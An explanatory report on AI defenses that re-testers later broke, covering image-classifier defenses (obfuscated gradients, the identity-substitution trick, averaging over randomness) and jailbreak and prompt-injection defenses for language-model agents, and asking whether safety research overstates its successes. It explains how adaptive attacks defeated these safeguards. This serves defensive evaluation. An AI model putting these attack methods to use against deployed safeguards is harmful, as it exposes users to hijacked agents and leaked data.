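# Published AI defenses that were later broken, and what they show about success-seeking in safety research

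## What does a defense paper claim, and how is the claim tested?

A machine-learning model that works well on ordinary inputs can still fail when someone tries to make it fail. A few invisible changes to a photograph can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, name the wrong object. An oddly worded request can get a chatbot to answer a question that its developer trained it to refuse. A defense is a method that researchers add to a model or system to keep it behaving correctly on such hostile inputs.

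Researchers have published many defenses since about 2017, at first mostly for image classifiers and later for language models. Other researchers have re-tested some of them, and most of those did far worse than in the original papers. As early as 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect". These results bear on whether safety research overstates its successes as much as research on making AI more capable does.

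### Hostile inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a standard case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend). A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat, with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, it labels the picture guacamole, with 99% confidence. The method for making such a picture is simple. Training a model means adjusting its internal parameters, step by step, in the direction that reduces its error. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and instead adjusts the picture in the direction that increases the error. Carlini conceded that nobody will ever attack anyone by making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, but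 he took the example as a sign that models can fail just as badly in cases that matter.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) use a harmless rule that the model must never write the word "purple". Any prompt that gets it to write "purple" is a jailbreak. Nobody can dispute whether the model broke this rule, so a failure must lie in the enforcement. The existing defenses they tried, some of which retrain the model while others process its input, failed even on this rule.

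In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to print a fixed phrase. The injection works if the model prints the phrase. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a goal of this kind when they re-tested one defense in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, whereas prompt injection is an outsider's attack on the user, who may lose private data or files if the model has access to them.

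### What the paper reports

Besides describing its method, a defense paper typically offers a threat model, a headline number and a comparison with earlier methods.

The threat model is the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants and knows, what the attacker may change, and what resources the attacker may use. In a common threat model for images, the attacker wants the model to give any wrong label, knows everything about the model, and may change each pixel value by at most a small amount, such as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Without such limits the claim means little, since an attacker could replace the whole image with a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues insist that critics keep to the limits too. If a defense is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that succeeds with a larger change may be worth publishing but does not break the defense.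 They acknowledge that pixel limits describe few real attackers, but they argue for using them because the limits are exact and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions as well.

For image classifiers, the main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) define it precisely in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. They define clean accuracy as the percentage of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly when unaltered and keeps the same label under every change that the threat model allows. In symbols, the classifier *c* must satisfy *c*(*x* + *δ*) = *c*(*x*) for all changes *δ* whose largest entry is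 at most *ε*. Most of the difficulty in this field comes from the words "for all", because a single permitted change that alters the label disqualifies the image.

Language-model papers usually report an attack success rate instead, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal, so lower is better for the defender. The original papers reported near-zero rates for most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues examined. But a low rate can still leave a system vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate also depends on what counts as success, which is trivial to decide when the target output is the word "purple" and hard when it is "harmful advice". In his talk, Carlini said he could find out in two days whether an image defense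 works, and that he did not think anyone in the world knew how to do the same for a language-model defense.

A defense paper then compares the new method with older ones, often in a table where the new method does best. The comparison is useful only if every defense faced a comparably strong attack under the same threat model. If one defense did better against a weak attack and another did better against a strong one, readers learn almost nothing about which to use.

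### Why a test can only lower the number

Clean accuracy is easy to measure by running the classifier on a sample of images and counting the correct answers. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on the worst case among all permitted changes to each image. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may move up to 8 steps in either direction, it can take 17 values, so one picture has roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 permitted versions. Random sampling can easily miss the worst one. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

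Researchers therefore run an attack, a program that searches for a damaging change. The usual choice, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error, then pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range. If the search succeeds, the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed search may have missed a damaging change. The share of images still classified correctly after a given attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

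Suppose a defended classifier correctly labels 1,000 unmodified test images, and attack A fools it on 400 of them. Robust accuracy is then at most 60%, and a paper that tried only attack A would report 60%. Attack B fools the classifier on 700 of the same images, which lowers the upper bound to 30%. Attack A also succeeded on 50 images that B missed, so the two attacks together fool the classifier on 750 images, and robust accuracy is at most 25%. The bound fell from 60% to 25% because the test included more attacks, although the defense stayed the same.

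The last step, from 30% to 25%, depends on how one counts. Averaging each attack's results separately and reporting the worst average gives 30%. Taking the worst result for each image and then averaging gives 25%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the second method because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image. They add that the two figures are often close in practice.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point in terms of statistical bias in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. In ordinary machine learning, the error on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate, which may be too high or too low but is right on average. The error under a particular attack is always biased towards making the defense look better. They call the gap between the true worst-case error and the measured error the model's "obscurity" to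 that attack. Suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 images above would survive every possible attack, though in practice nobody would know this number. The true error is then 80%. Attack A measured 40%, so the defense's obscurity to A is 40 percentage points. Its obscurity to the two attacks combined is 5 points.

Even a good attack misses weaknesses if it stops early. Doldo and colleagues found that the search needed a median of three steps to make an undefended classifier mislabel an image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Some images take thousands of steps, though, and a tester who stops at a hundred will record those as robust.

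A mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum robust accuracy, whereas testing with attacks gives only a maximum. But such proofs cover only the specific images tested, and most papers don't include one. According to Carlini and colleagues, the accuracy that proofs guaranteed in 2019 was often far below what the best unproven defenses appeared to reach. When a paper reports an attack success rate instead of accuracy, the measured rate is a minimum for what a better attacker would achieve.

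### Attackers who know the defense

A reported number is therefore only as reliable as the attack used to produce it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that an attack's strength depends on the defense it faces, since different defenses interfere with different attacks. This is why researchers distinguish between static and adaptive attacks. A static attack is a fixed set of hostile inputs, or a generic attack program, that the tester does not alter for the defense under test. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or adjusts with knowledge of that defense.

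Suppose, for example, that a defense cleans each picture with a noise filter before classifying it, and that the attack program cannot calculate through the filter which way to change the pixels. A generic attack makes no progress, and the defense looks excellent. But an attacker who knows about the filter can reason that it returns nearly the same picture that went in. The attacker then ignores the filter when working out how to change the pixels and puts it back when checking the result. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe this shortcut as often effective in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

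They also roughly estimate that hardly any defense papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But the label "adaptive" guaranteed little, because many authors reused an attack that had been adapted to an earlier defense. Much of the progress was lost when attention moved to language models. Nasr and colleagues found that most of these newer defenses were tested against published collections of old attack prompts or with generic attack programs given little computing power.

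Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows a system's design. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued then that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. After a leak, a key is much easier to replace than a whole design. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and allow a defense to keep secrets on two conditions: the defender can easily generate a new secret, and an attacker cannot work out the current one by querying the model. Drawing new random numbers for every input meets these conditions, but adding a single fixed random pattern to every output does not, because an attacker can find the pattern by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Nasr and colleagues are equally strict about the attacker's resources, and do not regard a defense as secure in the sense a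 cryptographer would accept if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours.

Real attackers often know less than this, and the rule can make a defense look less useful than it is. Uesato and colleagues thought much of the reported progress against fully informed attackers was illusory, but they credited the field with some real progress against attackers who have no access to the model. Carlini wondered in his talk whether the field had set itself too hard a problem. But most of the image papers at issue claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, so they have to be tested against one. Robustness against a fully informed attacker also covers attackers who know less, but the reverse isn't true.

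### Overclaims and motives

In this report, an overclaim is a published claim of performance that a proper test does not support, whether or not the authors meant to mislead. An honest mistake can produce one. In many kinds of research, a mistake can push a result up or down, but a bug in an attack nearly always raises the measured robust accuracy, so the author sees a good result and no sign that anything is wrong.

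Motives are harder to observe than overclaims. Success-seeking is the pull towards publishing results that show a method works or beats the best earlier result. Alarm-seeking is the pull towards publishing results that show a danger or a failure. People who have spent months building a defense have an obvious reason for success-seeking. People who re-test other researchers' defenses have some reason for alarm-seeking, because they probably get a better paper from breaking a defense than from finding that it held. Broken defenses are direct evidence of overclaiming but weaker evidence of success-seeking, because one-sided error alone would produce some of them.

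### Does robustness work count as safety research?

A serious objection to using this record as evidence about AI safety is that many of the papers came from machine-learning and computer-security groups with no particular interest in AI risk. Carlini told his alignment audience that he was a security person and probably one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment. When he and his colleagues listed the common reasons for studying defenses, they named stopping real attackers, measuring worst-case behavior and tracking progress towards human-level abilities, but not preventing loss of control over advanced AI. If safety research means work on catastrophic risks from future systems, a paper about misclassified images is evidence about the habits of a different field.

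Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against drawing the boundary there. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, and they count adversarial robustness among the field's technical topics. By that standard, work on stopping attackers or preventing worst-case failures qualifies, but work that uses robustness only to measure how human-like a model's vision is probably does not.

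Surveys of AI safety also include research on defenses. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that adversarial attacks and defenses formed one of four distinct clusters of terms. This doesn't show that every defense paper counts as safety research, because they left out papers that stated no safety motive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society, lists defenses against prompt injection among the priorities for AI agents.

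Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, motivated their 2018 paper by pointing to settings where failure could be catastrophic. Carlini gave his alignment audience a reason to care even when there is no attacker. He argued that if someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot do so, the model is unlikely to misbehave in the same way by chance.

The reply works for the subject matter but less well for the people. A researcher who built an image defense in 2018 to top a results table may share no colleagues, funders or convictions with someone who works on AI risk today, so evidence about one applies only loosely to the other. Jailbreak and injection defenses are more relevant, since their stated purpose is to stop a deployed system from doing harm. Even so, robustness is only one part of safety. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls it "often necessary but not sufficient".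 A system can perform reliably under attack and still do damage if the behavior itself is harmful.

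## What happened to the image-classifier defenses re-tested from 2018 to 2020?

Most of the evidence on image defenses comes from two studies. One re-tested nine papers from a single conference in 2018, and the other re-tested thirteen papers from three conference series in 2020. Only two of the twenty-two methods held up as originally claimed. A smaller study of detectors in 2017 had similar results.

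### Ten detectors in 2017

Some defenses try to detect hostile images and reject them, rather than label them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors, drawn from the first seven papers to propose them, and evaded all ten. They first used a strong attack designed without knowledge of the detector, and six of the ten did much worse than their authors believed. They then wrote attacks that searched for images that fool both the classifier and the detector.

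One detector, which monitors the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the hostile images that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack that also wasn't designed to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. An attack designed to evade the detector defeated it completely.

Another detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary pictures and those altered by an attack in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always zero because the makers of MNIST centered each digit on a larger blank grid. Attacks change those pixels, but an attacker who knew about the detector could leave them alone. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

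The best of the ten defenses runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejects a picture if the answers vary too much. The first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the hostile images. The defense would have looked successful if they had stopped there. They worked out why their search got stuck, rewrote its objective and reached a 98% success rate. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes about five times as large as without the detector, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

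The study's weak point is that Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because they could not get the original code, even on request. They found the inner-layer detector very hard to train, and part of its drop from 99% to 81% may be due to their version of it. This matters less for the adaptive attacks, which succeeded against all ten.

### Nine defenses from one conference

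In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. These were all the accepted papers that claimed robustness against a fully informed attacker without offering a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers who cannot see inside the model.

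Seven of the nine defenses depended on the same weakness, which Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. They got past six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model in each original paper. One of the six, local intrinsic dimensionality, was strictly speaking a measurement for studying hostile images, but its creators had also argued that a detector based on it would be hard to evade.

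The table compares the original claims with the re-tested accuracy. The 79% for thermometer encoding comes from the abstract of *Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues. The other claims are taken from Athalye and colleagues' descriptions of each paper.

| Defense | Images | Original claim (accuracy under attack) | Re-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 79% | 30% |
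| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | authors' adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | tested only with a one-step attack | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | over 95% | 55% |
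| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | claim stood | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Figures for different image sets are not comparable, because MNIST is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is much harder. The two defenses at the bottom that survived also differ greatly in strength. Both use adversarial training, which means training a model on hostile images until it labels them correctly. The cascade version survived partly because its authors had attacked it properly and claimed little. Its 16% accuracy is against changes half as large as those in the row above, and ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% against changes of that size.

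Thermometer encoding shows that a weak test can rank defenses in the wrong order. Buckman and colleagues reported that adding it to adversarial training raised the best known accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 79%. In the re-test, the combination reached only 30%, which made it much less robust than adversarial training alone.

The original experiments on thermometer encoding also contained a warning sign. Hostile images made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, but the attack with full access to the defended model cut it only to about 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything that one without it can, so the full-access attack should have cut accuracy at least as much. That it didn't meant it was missing hostile images that would have fooled the model.

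### How a defense can hide the gradient

Attack programs decide how to change a picture by following the gradient, a list of numbers with one for each pixel. Each number is how fast the classifier's error rises as that pixel gets brighter. A defense obfuscates the gradient if its design makes these numbers useless to the attacker even though changes within the permitted range can still make the classifier fail. Athalye and colleagues found three ways this happened.

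A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, as happens with operations such as rounding or sorting, whose output stays constant and then jumps. Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors wanted to make the classifier respond less linearly to its input, not to block attacks by shattering gradients. The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality compares a picture with its nearest neighbors, and an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck because the set of neighbors keeps changing. Athalye and colleagues avoided this gradient by making images that the undefended classifier mislabels with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

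A defense that makes random choices produces stochastic gradients. One of the nine resizes each picture by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one size and position is a poor guide to the next. The paper that introduced this defense tested it against an attack using a small collection of fixed resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled random patterns at each step and averaged the gradients. Accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. Averaging over ten random draws at each step also broke stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

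Gradients can vanish or explode in a long chain of calculations because the gradient of the chain is a product with one factor for each step. If every factor is 0.5, fifty steps shrink the gradient to less than a quadrillionth of its size, and if every factor is 2, they enlarge it more than a quadrillion times. PixelDefend has such a chain because it runs a large model over the picture repeatedly to make it more typical of the training data. The PixelDefend paper argued that this made an attack on the whole system impractical. The re-test replaced the chain with a simple approximation when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

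Defense-GAN was the only defense that the re-test broke partially. It replaces each picture of a digit with the closest picture that an image generator can produce, then classifies the replacement. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can produce pictures that look like one digit but get the label of another. A perfect version of the defense would return these pictures unchanged and so have 0% robust accuracy. The actual search for the closest picture is imperfect and shifts the attacker's picture slightly, which is enough to spoil the attack. A different attack worked 45% of the time, which gives the 55% in the table. The remaining robustness comes from the imperfect search, and nobody had shown that it would survive a better attack.

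### Getting past a step that has no gradient

Suppose a defense processes a picture *x* with a function *g* and passes the result to a classifier *f*, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). By the chain rule, the slope of the error with respect to a pixel is the slope of *g* multiplied by the slope of the classifier's error, so it is zero if the slope of *g* is zero.

Reducing the number of color levels is a simple case. Let *g* round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the slope of *g* at 100 is zero. Suppose the classifier's error would rise by 0.02 for each unit increase in the processed value. The attack program calculates 0.02 × 0 = 0 for this pixel. It gets the same answer for nearly every other pixel, so it leaves the image unchanged. But the pixel is still vulnerable, because raising it from 100 to 105 makes the processed value jump from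 96 to 112, and a change of 5 is well within the usual limit of 8.

The shortcut that works against a noise filter also works here, because *g*(*x*) stays close to *x*. Over any reasonable distance, the output of the rounding step rises by about one unit for each unit of input, just like the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of exactly 1. A program that attacks a network works in two passes. The forward pass calculates the output, and the backward pass calculates the gradient. The attacker keeps the real *g* on the forward pass and replaces it with the identity on the backward pass:

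∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇ₓ *f*(*x*), evaluated at the point *g*(*x*)

In the example, the estimate becomes 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The program raises the pixel a little at each step, and once the value passes 104, the processed pixel jumps to 112. The true slope is zero almost everywhere, so the estimate is wrong at any single point, but it matches the general trend and its errors largely cancel over many steps. The attack usually needs more steps than it would with an exact gradient.

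Keeping the real *g* on the forward pass matters because the gradient should describe the picture that the classifier actually receives. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the difficult step on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding. Their method, which they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, replaces the step only on the backward pass. The replacement does not have to be the identity, since any smooth function that resembles the difficult step will do. For thermometer encoding, whose output is not a picture, they replaced each sudden switch from zero to one with a gradual ramp.

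The same trick helped defeat image quilting, a more elaborate defense that Guo and colleagues proposed in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017). Quilting rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean photographs, replacing each patch of the input with one picked at random from the most similar patches in a database. The method is appealing because no pixel of the result comes from the attacker, but the attacker still influences which patches the program picks. The rebuilt picture also has to resemble the input, because otherwise the classifier could not label ordinary photographs, and this resemblance makes the identity function a good approximation of quilting.

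Athalye and colleagues combined the identity with averaging over the random choices. Accuracy fell from over 60% to zero under the smallest change the original paper considered, and every attack produced the wrong label they had picked in advance. In private correspondence, the defense's authors told them that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the process, which is a narrower claim than robustness against a fully informed attacker.

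### Thirteen more defenses in 2020

Carlini (2019) reports in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* that researchers had published several hundred defense papers by August 2019. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) still describe the robustness of models that read images as "largely unsolved".

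Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen of these papers for their 2020 study. Each had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, all leading conferences, so independent reviewers had judged it sound. If two defenses rested on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. Because the sample wasn't random, it is a poor guide to the share of all defenses that would fail. But they reported results for every defense they had initially selected. Twelve of the thirteen protect image classifiers, and the other detects hostile recordings in speech recognition.

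The re-testers circumvented all thirteen defenses. Before publication, they contacted the team behind each one and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams replied and confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not respond. This study is more convincing than the one from 2017 because of these confirmations and because the re-testers had the original code for all thirteen defenses. In 2017, the re-testers often had to rebuild the defenses.

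The attacks needed no new technical ideas, whereas the 2018 study had to develop new techniques. In one case the re-testers mostly ran a standard attack for longer. That defense combines several models and trains them to disagree about the wrong labels, and its reported accuracy was 48% after ten attack steps. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%. Taking 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Three repeats brought accuracy to 7%, and a different published attack eventually reduced it to zero.

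"Circumvented" covers a range of outcomes, however. Accuracy under attack fell from 57% to under 5% for a defense based on error-correcting codes. For another, which blends each input with other pictures, it fell only from about 57% to 44%, but the underlying model reached 42.5% without the blending, so the defense had added almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the original tests were adequate, not to reduce every defense to zero, and they allowed that some of the ideas might still have merit if tested properly.

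### k-Winners-Take-All

A neural network processes a picture in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. k-Winners-Take-All, a defense by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, keeps only the largest numbers in each list and sets the rest to zero. The version that Tramèr and colleagues tested keeps a tenth of the numbers. A tiny change to the picture can alter which numbers are among the largest, and the final output then jumps. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng designed the defense this way to destroy the gradient, although the 2018 study had already called hidden gradients a false source of security.

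On CIFAR-10 the authors reported 13.1% accuracy under attack with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps. They also tried adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack available without the gradient. But such images often fail to fool the original network, because two networks with the same design can learn quite different internal representations.

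Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps. The error moved up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find hostile images by luck. They then plotted how the model's output changed as they moved away from a picture in a random direction. The plot showed nearly flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, even for changes of no more than 0.1%. The slope of one stretch gave no information about the height of the next, which explained why ordinary gradient attacks failed.

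So they estimated the general trend around the picture instead, by averaging over 20,000 random changes of about the permitted size. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the model with ordinary training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. The damaging changes still existed, and the defense had only made them harder to find with one kind of search.

### A detector based on random noise

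*The Odds Are Odd*, by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, proposed a detector that assumes hostile images are fragile. A classifier gives each possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest. The detector adds random noise to the image many times and measures how much the winning label's lead over each other label shrinks on average. If any of these leads shrinks too much, the detector rejects the image.

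Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winning label on an ordinary photograph leads by 10 points, and by 9 after noise is added. The detector accepts the picture because the lead shrinks by only 1 point. Some attacks push the wrong label's score as high as they can. They might produce a lead of 40 points that noise reduces to 15, and the detector flags the picture because of the 25-point drop. Other attacks stop as soon as the label changes. They might produce a lead of half a point that noise turns into a deficit of 6, and the detector flags that 6.5-point drop too.

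The authors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. They had also tried an adaptive attack that averaged over the noise, but this attack was still designed to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, so it kept producing abnormally large leads.

Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary photograph from another class and changed the attacked picture until all its scores matched the photograph's. In the invented example, the hostile picture would then have an unsuspicious lead of 10. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise and needs more computation caught only 10%, because each of its tests has to be more lenient to keep the total number of false alarms constant. When the re-testers also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and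 was more likely to reject an ordinary picture than a hostile one.

### ME-Net, and how a defense can make things worse

ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, randomly deletes many of a picture's pixels and fills the gaps with a mathematical method for reconstructing incomplete tables. The classifier trains on pictures processed the same way. The defense resembles the input transformations that failed in 2018, but Yang and colleagues tested it much more thoroughly. They used the identity trick, attacks that do not need a gradient, and two adaptive attacks of their own.

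Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the main results of 35% accuracy with ordinary training and 50% with adversarial training. They then noticed that the original attack handled the random deletions poorly, because it restarted several times but still relied on a single random draw at each step. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws reduced accuracy to 15% and 32%. The 2018 study had included both parts of this attack, the identity and the averaging, but ME-Net had used only the identity.

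The 32% is a poor result, since the same network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used during training was probably too weak. Adversarial training works only if the hostile images in training are close to the worst possible ones. If a defense hampers the attack that produces them, the model learns to resist weak attacks but stays vulnerable to strong ones. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All also made adversarial training less effective.

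Training on damaged pictures does seem to have made ME-Net somewhat robust, though much less than its authors claimed. When the re-testers removed the deletion step and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, which is remarkable for a model that had never seen a hostile image in training.

### Why did adaptive testing not prevent this?

The defenses re-tested in 2020 failed even though adaptive testing had gone from rare to routine in three years. Tramèr and colleagues found no explicit adaptive analysis in three of the thirteen papers, but the researchers behind the other ten had tried to break their own defenses without success.

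A good adaptive attack is hard to design, and the first attempt often fails. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt failed in 2017 against the detector that switches off parts of the network. Because they were trying to break the detector, they took the failure as a sign that their attack was bad, whereas researchers testing their own defense can take the same result as a sign that the defense is good.

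Even careful researchers could choose the wrong goal for an attack. One of the thirteen defenses uses ten detectors, one for each class, and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues expected it to survive because its authors "seemed to have done everything right". The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the nine wrong classes. But raising all ten scores equally also serves that goal and leaves the chosen class unchanged, so even a perfect search could have succeeded without fooling the defense. The re-test instead tried to push one wrong class above all the others, did this for each class in turn and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, again below plain adversarial training.

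Other attacks failed because they were too complicated. One detector accepts a picture only if random noise leaves its label unchanged and a few steps of an attack would change it. The researchers who proposed it tested it with an attack that pursued four goals at once, with little control over how much each counted. Tramèr and colleagues made a picture that the classifier confidently mislabeled, then moved it gradually back towards the original until it passed both checks. This simpler attack reduced accuracy to zero, and the detector caught none of the pictures. Their attacks were simpler than the original ones in every case.

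Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier re-tests encouraged authors to reuse old adaptive attacks, because those re-tests usually showed only the final successful attack, without the failed attempts or the reasoning behind it. Their paper describes the whole process for each defense for this reason. They also argue that no fixed set of attacks can prove a defense works, since someone can build a weak defense that stops any particular attack. Even AutoAttack, the best automated attack program at the time, only partly succeeded against two defenses that they broke completely.

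The way papers get published also helps explain why re-testers kept breaking most of the defenses they examined even as adaptive testing spread. Authors who break their own defense normally abandon or repair it, so the broken version isn't published. The published defenses are those their authors failed to break, either because the defense was strong or because the attack was weak. More adaptive testing removes the defenses that are easiest to break, but most of the published ones can still be weak if strong defenses are rare.

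## What happened to the language-model defenses re-tested from 2024 to 2026?

Language-model defenses did about as badly as image defenses. In the broadest re-test, Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve defenses they chose, most with attack success rates above 90%. Smaller re-tests from 2024 to 2026 also found more failures than the original papers reported, but how many more varied widely with the model, the attacker's budget and the attacker's goal.

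Attacking text is harder for a program than attacking an image, because words can't change in small steps as pixels can. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the gradient may point to a spot between tokens that matches no token. The program has to pick a replacement that might help and then test it. One widely used program makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues describe such programs as slow, computationally demanding and often worse than skilled people. Nobody has an equivalent of projected gradient descent for text that is reliable and needs little computation, which helps explain why so many defense papers relied on lists of old attacks.

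### Two smaller studies of prompt injection

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or online payment. Three try to detect hidden instructions in the text a tool returns. Four change the model's input, for example by adding a warning or repeating the user's request after the tool's text. The last retrains the model on attacks it had resisted.

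Zhan and colleagues drew 100 cases at random from a benchmark in which the attacker wants the agent to do something harmful, such as send money or pass on health data. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the tools the attacker wants, which leaves little room for dispute. An agent that used the small open model Vicuna-7B followed the hidden instructions in 56% of cases with no defense and in 12% after the model was retrained as a defense. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the attack to each defense, it succeeded in more than half the cases against every defense they tried on either agent. One detector had caught 61% of the ordinary attacks, but it caught only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the other.

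That other agent used a version of Llama 3 specially trained for tool use, and ordinary attacks succeeded against it in only 9% of cases when it had no defense. The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against the defended agent. But the main results don't include an adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so it is hard to know how much protection the defenses still gave. Zhan and colleagues also wrote the prompts and did the retraining for several of the defenses themselves, so their study is better evidence that these ideas are weak than that any particular paper overclaimed.

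Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested five defenses to check the claims in their original papers. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, retrain a model to obey only the part of its input that holds the user's instruction. The original papers reported that a gradient-based attack succeeded in 4% of cases against StruQ and in none against SecAlign. Those tests mainly used one attack goal, making the model print a fixed phrase.

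Jia and colleagues downloaded the released models and gave the attacker many different goals, drawn from two sets of tasks that included spam detection, summarizing and multiple-choice questions. They scored how well the model did the attacker's task, from 0 to 1. Without adaptation, the same kind of gradient attack scored 0.80 and 0.88 on the two sets against StruQ, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. An adapted version scored 1.00 on both sets against StruQ, and 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. For StruQ, most of the gap between the claimed and re-tested results came from varying the attacker's goal, and adaptation added the rest. The attack takes so much computing that they tested only 50 cases from one set and 25 from the other.

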